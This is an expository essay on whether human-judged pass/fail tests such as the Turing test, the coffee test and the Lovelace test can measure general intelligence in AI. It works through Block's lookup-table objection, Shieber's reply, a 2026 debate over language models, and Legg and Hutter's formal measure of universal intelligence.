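# Can Human-Judged Pass/Fail Tests Measure General Intelligence in AI?

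## What human-judged pass/fail tests are and what they claim to measure

The coffee test is a proposed test of machine intelligence in which a robot has to enter a home it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest rules. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary house or flat. It has to ring or knock, explain itself to the householder, wait for an invitation, find the kitchen, find the coffee and whatever equipment the household owns, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team that built the robot and no special knowledge of robotics.

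A human-judged pass/fail test sets a machine one task, and one or more people (the judges) decide whether it passed. If the task is to make a cup of coffee, for example, a person decides whether the coffee is acceptable. The closest everyday equivalent is a driving test, in which one examiner watches one drive and decides whether the driver gets a licence.

A test that lacks any of these features is a different kind of test. A chess match against a champion ends in a win or a loss, but the rules of chess decide the result and anyone can check the moves afterwards. School-leaving exams have human markers, but they cover many subjects and produce marks. The yes-or-no result is the easiest feature to overlook, because organisers often turn the votes of many judges into a percentage. The test is still pass/fail if the organisers have set a pass threshold, a figure the machine must reach, and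 use it to declare a pass or a fail.

The nearest established term for these tests is "human discrimination", which Hernández-Orallo (2016) uses in *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers test AI systems. It covers assessments in which people observe, examine or interview a system, or compare it with humans. He contrasts it with benchmarks, which are collections of set problems, and with matches in which systems play one another. He describes human discrimination as usually informal and subjective, and as not very common in AI apart from the Turing test and its variants.

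### Turing's imitation game

The Turing test is by far the older and better known of these tests. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question of whether machines can think. He thought it would be absurd to answer it by surveying how people use the words, so he replaced the question with a game. A man and a woman, labelled X and Y, sit apart from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. Everyone types so that the players' voices don't reveal the answer. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing.

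Turing then asked whether, if a machine took the man's part, the interrogator would go wrong as often as in the game between a man and a woman. That comparison was the original scoring rule, and it sets no fixed pass mark. If men pretending to be women fool interrogators 40 per cent of the time, the machine's pass mark is 40 per cent. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who introduced Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, stresses this point against readers who treat the man-and-woman game as a distraction. He also thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted the machine to impersonate a woman in particular. In the version used today, the three-party Turing test, the players' sex is irrelevant. A judge chats with a human and a machine at once and must say which is the human.

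Turing's paper is about thinking, not general intelligence, but it contains the idea that links the two, which is that questions and answers can bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player declines to write the sonnet and, after about thirty seconds, gets the sum wrong by a hundred. An interrogator can move from verse to arithmetic to chess within a minute, so the single task of holding a conversation can draw on many others. Turing deliberately excluded physical skill, so the interrogator may not demand practical demonstrations.

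Later in the paper, before answering objections, Turing made the prediction that contains its most famous number. He believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The machine would therefore fool interrogators at least 30 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so interrogators could still do much better than chance. Turing presented this as conjecture, which he thought harmless as long as it was clearly distinguished from proved fact. He did not write that a machine reaching the figure would count as thinking.

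Later organisers turned Turing's forecast into differing pass thresholds. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler, 2009) describes the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991, as an award for the first computer to fulfil the forecast, and gives the record at the time as 3 judges convinced out of 12. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives the expected condition for the contest's $100,000 prize as fooling half the judges over thirty minutes, with sound and pictures as well as text. At a separate event in 2014, a chatbot fooled about a third of the judges in conversations of a few minutes, which Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* calls enough for "a shallow victory". The 2014 result passes the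 30 per cent threshold but not the half-the-judges one, and the Loebner record passes neither. Turing's own comparative rule can't be applied to either result without also running the game between a man and a woman.

Hernández-Orallo goes further and says that Turing meant the game as a philosophical device, which people have since mistaken for an actual test. There is some support for this. When Turing considered simply trying the experiment, his short answer was that he was asking about imaginable computers, not the ones then available. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Copeland quotes, remembered the paper as propaganda more than as a contribution to philosophy. But in a 1952 radio discussion Turing did call the game a test, said the machine would pass if its pretence was reasonably convincing, and wanted a jury of people who were not experts on machines. So "misunderstood" seems too strong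 to me, except perhaps as a judgement based on the paper alone, and the organisers' main addition was the number.

Turing proposed both the test and the idea of passing it, but the fixed threshold came from others. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose the game because it does not talk like a person. Copeland concludes that Turing was offering a criterion for thinking rather than a definition, so passing is evidence that a machine thinks, but failing leaves the question open.

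### Three later proposals

The coffee test also began as a forecast, though a pessimistic one. In a 2007 interview, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said that we would never see a robot that makes a cup of coffee. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post from that July, quotes his remarks at length, but they don't propose a test. A participant in an October 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee turned them into one. The participant's account, Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, calls the task a *pons asinorum* for robots, meaning an early hurdle that stops those who can't go further. Adams and colleagues made a bigger claim when they published nearly the same rules in 2012, calling the task a "Turing test equivalent" for machines with bodies, although they still listed it as one of seven milestones on the way to human-level intelligence. MIRI quotes a shorter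 version, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and co-authors, that doesn't mention a householder. Neither version names a judge, but in the full rules the householder is the obvious candidate, since the coffee has to suit that person's taste.

Goertzel also proposed the robot college student test. He would accept that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists once a robot can enrol at a human university, take classes as human students do, and get its degree. The university's teachers and examiners judge the robot by marking its coursework and exams, and nobody asks them whether it is intelligent. This is a borderline case of a human-judged pass/fail test, because a degree consists of many separately marked tasks and only the final award is a yes or a no. In 2013, MIRI guessed that this test was harder than the coffee test, and the coffee test harder than the Turing test. It could only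 guess, because a pass in one test does not convert into a score on another.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test in 2001. It is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had no pretensions to originate anything. To pass, a machine must produce something, such as a story, through a repeatable process, not a hardware fault, and its designers must be unable to explain how it did so. The judge is therefore the designer, or somebody with the designer's knowledge and resources. In Mark Riedl's 2014 revision, Lovelace 2.0, a judge asks for a creative work that meets certain constraints and decides whether the result meets them, while a second person checks that the request would be reasonable for an average human.

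### What general intelligence means

General intelligence is the ability to do well across many different tasks, including, importantly, tasks one has not prepared for. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, but Adams and colleagues point out that it could not apply that skill to any other kind of problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it.

Researchers who would accept this much still disagree about what to look for. Goertzel's definition, which MIRI quotes, is "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited computational resources". The phrase "limited computational resources" makes efficiency part of intelligence. If two robots make equally good coffee but one needs a thousand times the computation, it is less intelligent by this definition. A judge watching them make coffee couldn't see that difference.

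*Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) defines general intelligence as the skills needed to acquire a wide range of specific knowledge, or "the ability to learn anything". On this view, a system that can do very little on its first day might still rank high, and the relevant evidence is how much it learns afterwards. If a robot makes coffee at the first attempt but its builders had already trained it in ten thousand kitchens, its success is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it seems.

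In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a statistical notion of general intelligence. His general factor, *g*, is a single dimension meant to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. According to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction to the field, this notion inspired the concept of AGI. Evidence for a general factor has to come from many test-takers on many tasks, because a single result on one task, such as making a cup of coffee, can't show a correlation. The pattern is loose even among humans. Adams and colleagues note that a person's skill in one domain is often well above or below their skill in another, which is part of why some psychologists turned to theories of several intelligences.

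These definitions can also lead to different conclusions about the same machine. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best specialised programs of the day. More hardware would improve it in many areas at once, so anyone comparing copies with different amounts of hardware would find correlated scores, much as psychologists do among people. Yet the bundle might be unable to handle an unfamiliar problem or apply what it learned in one area to another, so it could count as general under the statistical definition but not under Voss's.

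### Validity and reliability

Reliability and validity are two ways to judge any of these tests. A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, as a bathroom scale does when it shows 70 kilograms three times in a row. It is valid if it measures what people say it measures. A reliable scale may be a valid measure of weight, but it is not a valid measure of fitness, because a rower and someone who never exercises can both weigh 90 kilograms.

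Repeating a human-judged test means running it with other judges, on other days and with other samples of the task. The coffee test leaves a lot of room for variation, since one kitchen may have a pod machine and another a stovetop pot, and some householders are fussier than others. Adams and colleagues warn that a loosely specified task can produce a convincing demonstration that other researchers then struggle to duplicate or compare. Results are also less reliable when there are few judges. Suppose a contest has twelve judges and a threshold of 30 per cent, so that a machine needs four votes. A machine that fools one judge in five on average will still get at least four votes by luck in about one contest in five, assuming the judges decide independently.

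A test's validity depends on what a pass is taken to show. The coffee test is about as valid as a test can be of whether a robot can make coffee in a strange house, but people usually take a pass to show general intelligence, which is a much larger claim. They usually make the same claim about the Turing test. The Foresight Institute account records two complaints about the Turing test made at the Tennessee workshop. The first was that it sets the bar too high. The second was that it has a validity problem, because a machine has to fool a judge as well as show basic intelligence, so the verdict partly measures skill at deception.

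### The positions and the points in dispute

There are three main positions on whether human judges' pass/fail verdicts can measure general intelligence. Some people hold that only a generally intelligent system could pass a sufficiently open-ended task, such as unrestricted conversation or working in an unfamiliar kitchen. Others would replace the single verdict with test batteries (large sets of tasks scored by fixed rules) or formal mathematical measures. Still others would keep human judges but have them grade real work, which is related to Nils Nilsson's proposal to test machines on the jobs people do for pay. The three groups disagree about whether one task can represent many, what information a pass/fail verdict loses compared with a score, whether different judges reach the same verdict, whether the tests favour human-like minds, and whether a verdict is useful feedback for training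 a machine.

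## The case that passing an open-ended test shows general intelligence

People who think that one conversation can show general intelligence rely on the judge's freedom to ask anything. Turing's sample questions illustrate this freedom by moving from a sonnet to a sum to a chess problem. He also wrote that examiners already play his game, without the second player, when they use an oral exam to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a sonnet's writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the writer replies that it wouldn't scan. Memorising answers to everything an examiner might ask about a sonnet is much harder than memorising the sonnet itself.

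Turing may have borrowed the idea from René Descartes, according to the foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008). Descartes thought that conversation would always separate people from machines, because even the most stupid people can talk sensibly. Stuart Shieber (2004), a Harvard computer scientist, compares the test to measuring length. To find out whether a stick is a metre long, you compare it with something you already take to be a metre long. The Turing test does the same with a human in place of the metre rule. The analogy is limited because a ruler compares only length, while a judge comparing two conversations may react to many things besides intelligence.

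### Dennett's quick probe

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this argument explicitly in his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*. He assumed that anything that could win the imitation game under unrestricted questioning could also do indefinitely many other things that clearly take intelligence. He called this the quick-probe assumption, because it lets a judge infer a wide range of abilities from a short test.

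His comparison is a test for great cities. A city is great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A city that can supply all of these almost certainly has plenty of other museums, concerts and restaurants, so the visitor doesn't need to survey them, even though the fish dish itself doesn't make a city great.

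Dennett thought conversation worked this way because ordinary sentences draw on so much knowledge. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a committee refuses a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. Here "they" means the group, but if the verb were "feared", it would mean the committee. Grammar doesn't settle this, so the reader has to know something about committees, parades and violence. Language models now handle such sentences easily, so a judge who wanted a hard probe today would need different sentences.

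The argument could fail if the test's contents are known in advance. In the city test, a tourist board that knew the list could rent a Rembrandt and hire an orchestra, and its town would pass without being great. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The flawed Turing test* argues that conversation has the same problem, because if a judge can think up a decisive question, the designer can too, and can then store the answer. The quick probe predicts wide competence only if the judge asks things that the builders did not prepare for, and the definition of general intelligence has the same requirement.

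### A pass as evidence

James Moor had already made the more modest claim in 1976 that a pass is good inductive evidence of thinking, not a proof or definition of it, as Shieber explains in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). Moor also argued that nobody would care that a computer had learned one more game unless we could learn something about thinking in the ordinary sense from its success. This was his reply to people who said that Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines think, not answer it.

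The inductive argument has two steps. The judge sees a number of sensible replies and concludes that the machine can reply sensibly in general, much as someone who keeps drawing red marbles from a jar concludes that the rest are probably red. The judge then infers intelligence from that general ability, which Moor defended on the grounds that intelligence is a good explanation of it. Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that the machine's following a computational procedure was a better explanation. Moor answered that intelligence explained the behaviour at least as well, but he accepted that new evidence might change the conclusion.

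On this view, how strongly a pass supports general intelligence depends on how often systems without it would also pass. Suppose a generally intelligent system passes nine times in ten and any other system passes once in a hundred. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of general intelligence by 90. If other systems pass half the time, it multiplies them by only 1.8. Dennett and Moor's argument therefore requires that the test be hard to pass without general intelligence. The most famous objection to the test is a hypothetical machine that lacks general intelligence but would pass every time.

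### Block's lookup table

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy sketched this machine in 1956, as Shieber notes in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), and Ned Block described it fully in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post that defends such tests, calls the possibility of memorised behaviour the best argument against them.

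Block begins by making the test as strong as he can. He removes the human judges, who might reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like or accept a stupid one because they are gullible. He then considers the claim that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to anything anyone might say, whether or not anyone ever says it. He assumes for the sake of argument that somebody could define "sensible". By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

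He then points out that people can type only so much in an hour and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which everything one party says is sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

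The machine stores this list and uses it to look up each reply. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, and types the fourth. It therefore has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the judge says for the whole hour, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers thought of the replies, including any good puns.

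Block concludes that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, because how a system produces the behaviour also matters. He doesn't require a machine to work as we do, and would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked on quite different principles. He rules out only processing as simple as searching a list, and admits that he can't say exactly what richer processing would have to include.

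The argument also applies to robots. If a robot's cameras record each image as a finite grid of dots, the robot could see only finitely many sequences of images in an hour, and programmers could store a movement for each. Such a robot could pass the coffee test in any kitchen with no more intelligence than the conversation machine.

If general intelligence means doing well across many different tasks, including ones a system was not prepared for, the table still seems to be a counterexample. It does well at every task a judge can set by keyboard, but it was prepared for all of them. Someone who saw only its answers could not tell that they were prepared in advance.

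### How big the table would be

The obvious reply is that nobody could build it. Block quotes an old estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

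Block also describes a smaller version that stores a tree. For each thing the judge might say, the tree holds only one reply, then branches again for each thing the judge might say next. Only the judge's sentences multiply the branches, so by Block's figures 50 of them produce 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. This halves the exponent but does not help much in practice. The table below shows how quickly the tree outgrows any possible store, using limits from physics that Shieber cites.

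| Sentences from the judge | Branches in the tree | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | A very large database |
| 2 | 10³⁰ | Far more than all the world's computers could hold |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | Seth Lloyd's estimate of the universe's capacity in bits, leaving out gravity |
| 8 | 10¹²⁰ | The estimate in bits with gravity included |
| 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ | An hour's conversation |

Block thinks his argument survives this objection because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He adds that physics might allow the machine if matter somewhere in the universe were infinitely divisible and could hold unlimited information in a small space. He also suggests a smaller machine that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with the tricks that Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot ELIZA used to keep people talking,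 such as turning a user's statement into a question. Real people get bored, misread things and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them would not need perfect replies.

### Shieber's reply

Shieber accepts that a lookup table could in principle pass the test, and therefore that passing does not logically guarantee intelligence. He asks whether a pass could still show, with a tiny chance of error, that a machine is not such a table. He draws on the interactive proof, a computer science idea in which one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable questions.

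His illustration uses two large networks of dots and lines. Peter claims that the networks have different structures, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one of them, scrambles the positions of its dots, and asks Peter which one it was. He can work it out if the structures differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and will be right half the time. If he were guessing, his chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Victoria still has no proof in the traditional sense, but she has little reason to doubt his claim.

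Shieber applies the same reasoning to conversation in two stages. He first shows that the machine has a general capacity and has not just been lucky. Suppose a machine has this capacity if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible lines of questioning. If we test a machine without the capacity on *k* of them, picked at random, the chance that it handles at least three quarters is less than e^(−*k*/16), which is about one in 500 for 100 tests. For 300 tests Shieber gives one in ten billion, but his formula yields about one in 140 million. He says that testing the whole of humanity at that rate should produce no false passes, but the corrected figure would allow a few dozen. The error doesn't affect the argument, because 1,000 tests bring the chance down to about one in 10²⁷.

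The second stage uses physics to rule out the table. A machine that had memorised only the questions it received would need little storage, but one that can answer half of all possible questions from memory needs storage that grows exponentially with question length. By Shannon's estimate, each character of English carries about one bit of information, so every extra character roughly doubles the number of possible questions. Shieber estimates that the accessible universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits, and uses a limit of 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. The table exceeds that limit after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say aloud. Even if the limit were 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would exceed it after about 800 words.

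He estimates the limit from the time since the Big Bang, which restricts how much of the universe could affect a machine here and now, and from the holographic principle, under which a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold. If the principle is right, Block can't avoid the limit by supposing that matter is infinitely divisible.

The test would have to be somewhat longer than Shieber suggests. Only the judge's words count towards the 140, and judges usually type. At 40 words a minute, typing 140 words takes three and a half minutes, not counting the time spent reading replies. With the unpadded limit of 10¹²⁰ bits, the judge needs about 80 words, or two minutes of typing. A five-minute test is therefore long enough, but not by a huge margin, despite the size of the cosmological numbers.

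The assumption about random questions is harder to satisfy. Real judges don't draw from all possible questions, and many ask where you're from and what you do for a living. A machine that has stored good answers to the likely questions can get through many conversations with far fewer than 10¹²⁰ entries. Shieber sees this danger in what his field calls the "cooked demo", in which the questioner stays on topics the machine handles well. A reader of the transcript can't tell whether this happened, so a published conversation is much weaker evidence for readers than for an honest judge.

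He also describes a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. The judges would be talking to each other, and each would be right to think the other was intelligent. Organisers therefore have to control the conditions, because two passes may be no better evidence than one, or no evidence at all.

### Does the reply answer Block?

Block asked whether intelligence simply is the capacity to behave sensibly, and Shieber concedes that it is not. Once a defender adds that the machine must not use an exponentially large store, the definition of intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the machine, which is Block's view. Shieber does show that a judge can check that internal condition from outside.

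Shieber's argument answers the lookup-table objection as far as complete tables are concerned. A test, like a thermometer, doesn't have to work in every logically possible world, and a complete table can't be built because it would be larger than the universe.

Shieber assumes, without showing, that anything small enough to build and good enough to pass is intelligent. He says openly that some argument other than Block's lookup machine might still defeat the test. Block's hybrid is one candidate, at least against judges who ask predictable questions. Block also imagines computers that simulate a particular person's particles, neurons or psychology. He calls them arguably unintelligent although they need no gigantic table, but he later told Shieber that a passage making this claim went too far. These examples are much less convincing than the lookup machine, because a full simulation of somebody's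 reasoning has the rich processing that the table lacks.

### The 2026 dispute over language models

The argument became more urgent when language models began to do well in real Turing tests, one of them with a win rate of 73 per cent. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. They treat Turing-test success as part of a larger body of evidence, which also includes performance comparable to that of human experts. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that no single test is definitive and any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that evidence accumulates. They also argue that we credit other people with general intelligence without looking inside their heads, usually on much weaker evidence than language models now provide.

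This view is closer to Moor's than to Dennett's. A pass raises the probability of general intelligence, and success at other kinds of task raises it further. The view also moves away from the idea that one open-ended test could settle the matter, because if the evidence has to accumulate, the Turing test alone is not enough.

The fullest reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's longer version of their response in Nature. They argue that systems can pass Turing tests by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges, and that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, for example, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even ones they had never seen, but few would say the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent comparison, language models often gave news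 sources the same reliability ratings as human evaluators. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to answer confidently.

That difference is real, but the researchers found it by studying behaviour. A judge could also find it by asking the machine about a doubtful source and then asking how sure it was. The difference is therefore more a reason to ask tougher questions than to reject questioning as a test.

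A shorter reply in Nature, Vannacci's *AI and the human mind* (2026), objects to the comparison with people. It argues that intelligence is the only explanation we have for what people do, because we don't fully understand how human minds work. But we do know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this explains their behaviour without appealing to intelligence. Stalker made the same objection to Moor. The objection would seem to apply to people too if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, yet people would still be intelligent.

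Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who commented on the Daily Nous article, has a better version. He says we infer intelligence because it best explains the behaviour we see, so we should also consider everything else we know. In a grocer's shop, a glance is normally enough to tell you that something is fruit. It would no longer be enough if you knew that people had spent years making convincing imitations and that some might be on the shelf. Similarly, a conversation is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine that engineers have trained on human writing.

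Maudlin also thinks the size of the lookup table was always irrelevant, and that language models now show that an unintelligent system with generally good output can be much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. The fruit argument doesn't depend on that assumption. It implies only that a pass by a language model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same performance by a stranger, and it doesn't establish how much weaker.

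Other critics doubt that human-level intelligence is a single thing. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes it as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in Nature's headline may be yes in one sense and no in another. Daniel Story, also writing on Daily Nous, sees a related problem in the Nature article's definition. The article defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but dismisses the demand for a body as human-centred bias. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, a machine could pass every conversation test and still not meet that definition.

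### What follows from a pass

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, defends Turing by giving up the idea that his test detects intelligence. He argues that a pass shows only that a judge considered the machine intelligent. He compares this judge to one on a television cooking competition, who may mark down a good dish because they dislike blue cheese. The winner made the dish those judges preferred that day, but isn't necessarily the best chef.

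For this reason, Rapaport thinks we should ask whether a language model consistently passes many Turing tests with many judges. He considers it a mistake to ask whether it has passed "the" Turing test, because there is more than one. He borrows Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. An ordinary user who chats with a model and treats it as a knowledgeable person has in effect passed it, often without realising there was a test. An expert looking for missing abilities may fail the same model. According to Rapaport, language models have passed with ordinary users but have not won general acceptance from experts who probe them.

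This weakens the case for treating a pass as a measurement, although it is consistent with Dennett's argument. He meant his quick probe to be hard, and friendly conversation tests very little. But in 1952 Turing wanted a jury of people who were not experts on machines, and they might well have a friendly chat. The more the value of a pass depends on expert questioning, the less a test with a non-expert jury can show.

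Rapaport is more worried about what people do after a machine has passed. Fluent conversation encourages them to trust its answers, but fluency and accuracy are separate abilities. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI summary described Grier as an actor, a comedian and an associate professor of science and technology policy, combining two men with the same name. The summary read well, and he found the mistake only because he checked.

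He also lists 18 things that a sceptical judge might look for, including memory of earlier conversations, acting without a prompt, revising beliefs, and caring whether a statement is true. He warns that models may already do some of these things, and some now do. For example, he saw no evidence that language models could make plans for themselves to carry out, but AI agents now plan and complete long software tasks. A judge who checked the whole list would have much better grounds for a verdict than one who had a five-minute chat. That judge would also have 18 separate results, which is close to a test battery that could replace the verdict.

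## The case for scored test batteries and formal measures instead

A judge who worked through Rapaport's whole list would finish with 18 results. Supporters of test batteries would keep the results but replace the judge with fixed scoring rules. Other researchers avoid choosing tasks by defining general intelligence with a formula that covers every task a computer could generate.

### Twelve criteria for a good test

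Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, surveyed the tests researchers had proposed and listed 12 properties a good test should have. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, used the same list to reject single-task, pass/fail tests.

| Criterion | What a good test does | McPherson's objection to single-task tests |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Captures intelligence, not something related to it | Success at one task can't show that a machine adapts to unforeseen ones |
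| Informative | Gives a number, or several | A pass or a fail can't separate machines of similar ability |
| Wide range | Covers low intelligence up to superhuman | Without a number, there is no range to speak of |
| General | Works for anything from a fly to a learning program | Testing a simple animal or a modest program would reveal nothing useful |
| Dynamic | Takes account of learning over time | "You failed" is too little feedback to learn from |
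| Unbiased | Favours no culture or species | People choose tasks that seem to them to need intelligence |
| Fundamental | Needs no revision as knowledge and technology change | A task that seems to need general intelligence today may not seem so later |
| Formal | Has a precise, ideally mathematical, statement | Nobody has stated these tests mathematically |
| Objective | Doesn't depend on anyone's opinion | Human judges decide the result |
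| Fully defined | Leaves no part unspecified | The rules leave gaps about the setting and procedure |
| Universal | Is not centred on humans | The tasks are ones that interest humans |
| Practical | Runs quickly and automatically | Judges are slow, cost money and make results hard to repeat |

Several of the twelve objections overlap, so there are perhaps six or seven distinct ones. The complaints about information, range and feedback all come from the lack of a score, and "unbiased" and "universal" are nearly the same criterion. McPherson nevertheless concludes that batteries are better "in every consideration". His two examples are ARC, a collection of abstract visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, and a set of maths olympiad problems for primary school children.

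Legg and Hutter thought batteries of human intelligence tests solved only part of the problem, and proposed a formula instead.

### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the formula in full. It starts from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on. At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Psychologists test animals in much the same way, rewarding a rat with food because they can't explain the task to it.

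An agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, Υ(π) is its score, and μ is one environment. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. To get the score, we multiply the agent's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight, 2^(−*K*(μ)), and add up the results (Σ).

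There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for every extra bit of complexity. This follows Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. IQ tests depend on the same principle. If a question asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58.

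Suppose there were only two environments, one of 3 bits and one of 10. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. A generalist agent expects a reward of 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.4 in the complex one. A specialist expects nothing in the simple environment and the full reward of 1 in the complex one. Their scores are

$$\Upsilon(\text{generalist}) = \frac{0.8}{8} + \frac{0.4}{1024} \approx 0.1004$$

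$$\Upsilon(\text{specialist}) = \frac{0}{8} + \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.0010$$

The generalist scores about 100 times as much. Even an agent that earned 0.01 in the simple environment and nothing in the other would beat the specialist. But an agent that mastered 100 different 10-bit environments would score about 0.098, nearly as much as the generalist, so complex environments count if an agent can handle enough of them.

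Deep Blue gets a very low score for the same reason as the specialist. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learning program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten, the program repeats whatever has worked best, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose to Deep Blue at chess but ranks above it in universal intelligence, because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

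The measure also favors fast learning, since an agent misses rewards while it is still working out the rules. It ignores how much computation the agent uses. Some researchers make efficiency part of the definition of intelligence, but Legg and Hutter reply that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

### Why nobody can calculate it

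Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed. To be sure that a 10-bit program is the shortest one that describes an environment, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Running them all wouldn't always show you, because some programs never stop and there is no general method for telling which. Even if you knew the complexity of all the infinitely many environments, you could test an agent in only a finite sample of them.

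Legg and Hutter accept this and say they have defined intelligence, not built a test for it. They compare their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so statisticians check for many and accept that they may miss one. If we defined randomness as passing those checks, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

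The second difficulty is that a program's length depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of that program. But a difference of a few bits can change the agents' ranking. If the first environment takes 10 bits to describe on another machine and the second takes 3, the specialist scores 0.125 and the generalist about 0.051.

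In a more extreme case, somebody might choose a reference machine with chess built in as a one-bit program. Chess would then have a weight of one half, and Deep Blue would score very high. Legg and Hutter would rule this out by allowing only simple reference machines. They expect the choice among simple machines to have little effect on how highly intelligent agents rank, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant way to pick one. Somebody therefore still has to choose the machine, much as the designer of a test battery has to choose the tasks and their weights.

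### Versions that people can run

A workable test could generate environments at random, put an agent in each and weight the agent's rewards by a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. One candidate, Levin's Kt complexity, depends on a program's running time as well as its length, so a short program that takes a very long time to run no longer counts as simple.

Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt complexity in the C-Test, which asks people or machines to complete sequences of letters. One question of complexity 12 gives a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The next letter is g, because the question alternates between two sequences: a, z, y, x, which runs backwards through the alphabet, and a, c, e, which takes every second letter going forwards. When people took the test, the results were intuitively reasonable, and Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition that had produced a usable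 test. They object that the test-taker only watches a pattern and never acts, whereas success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

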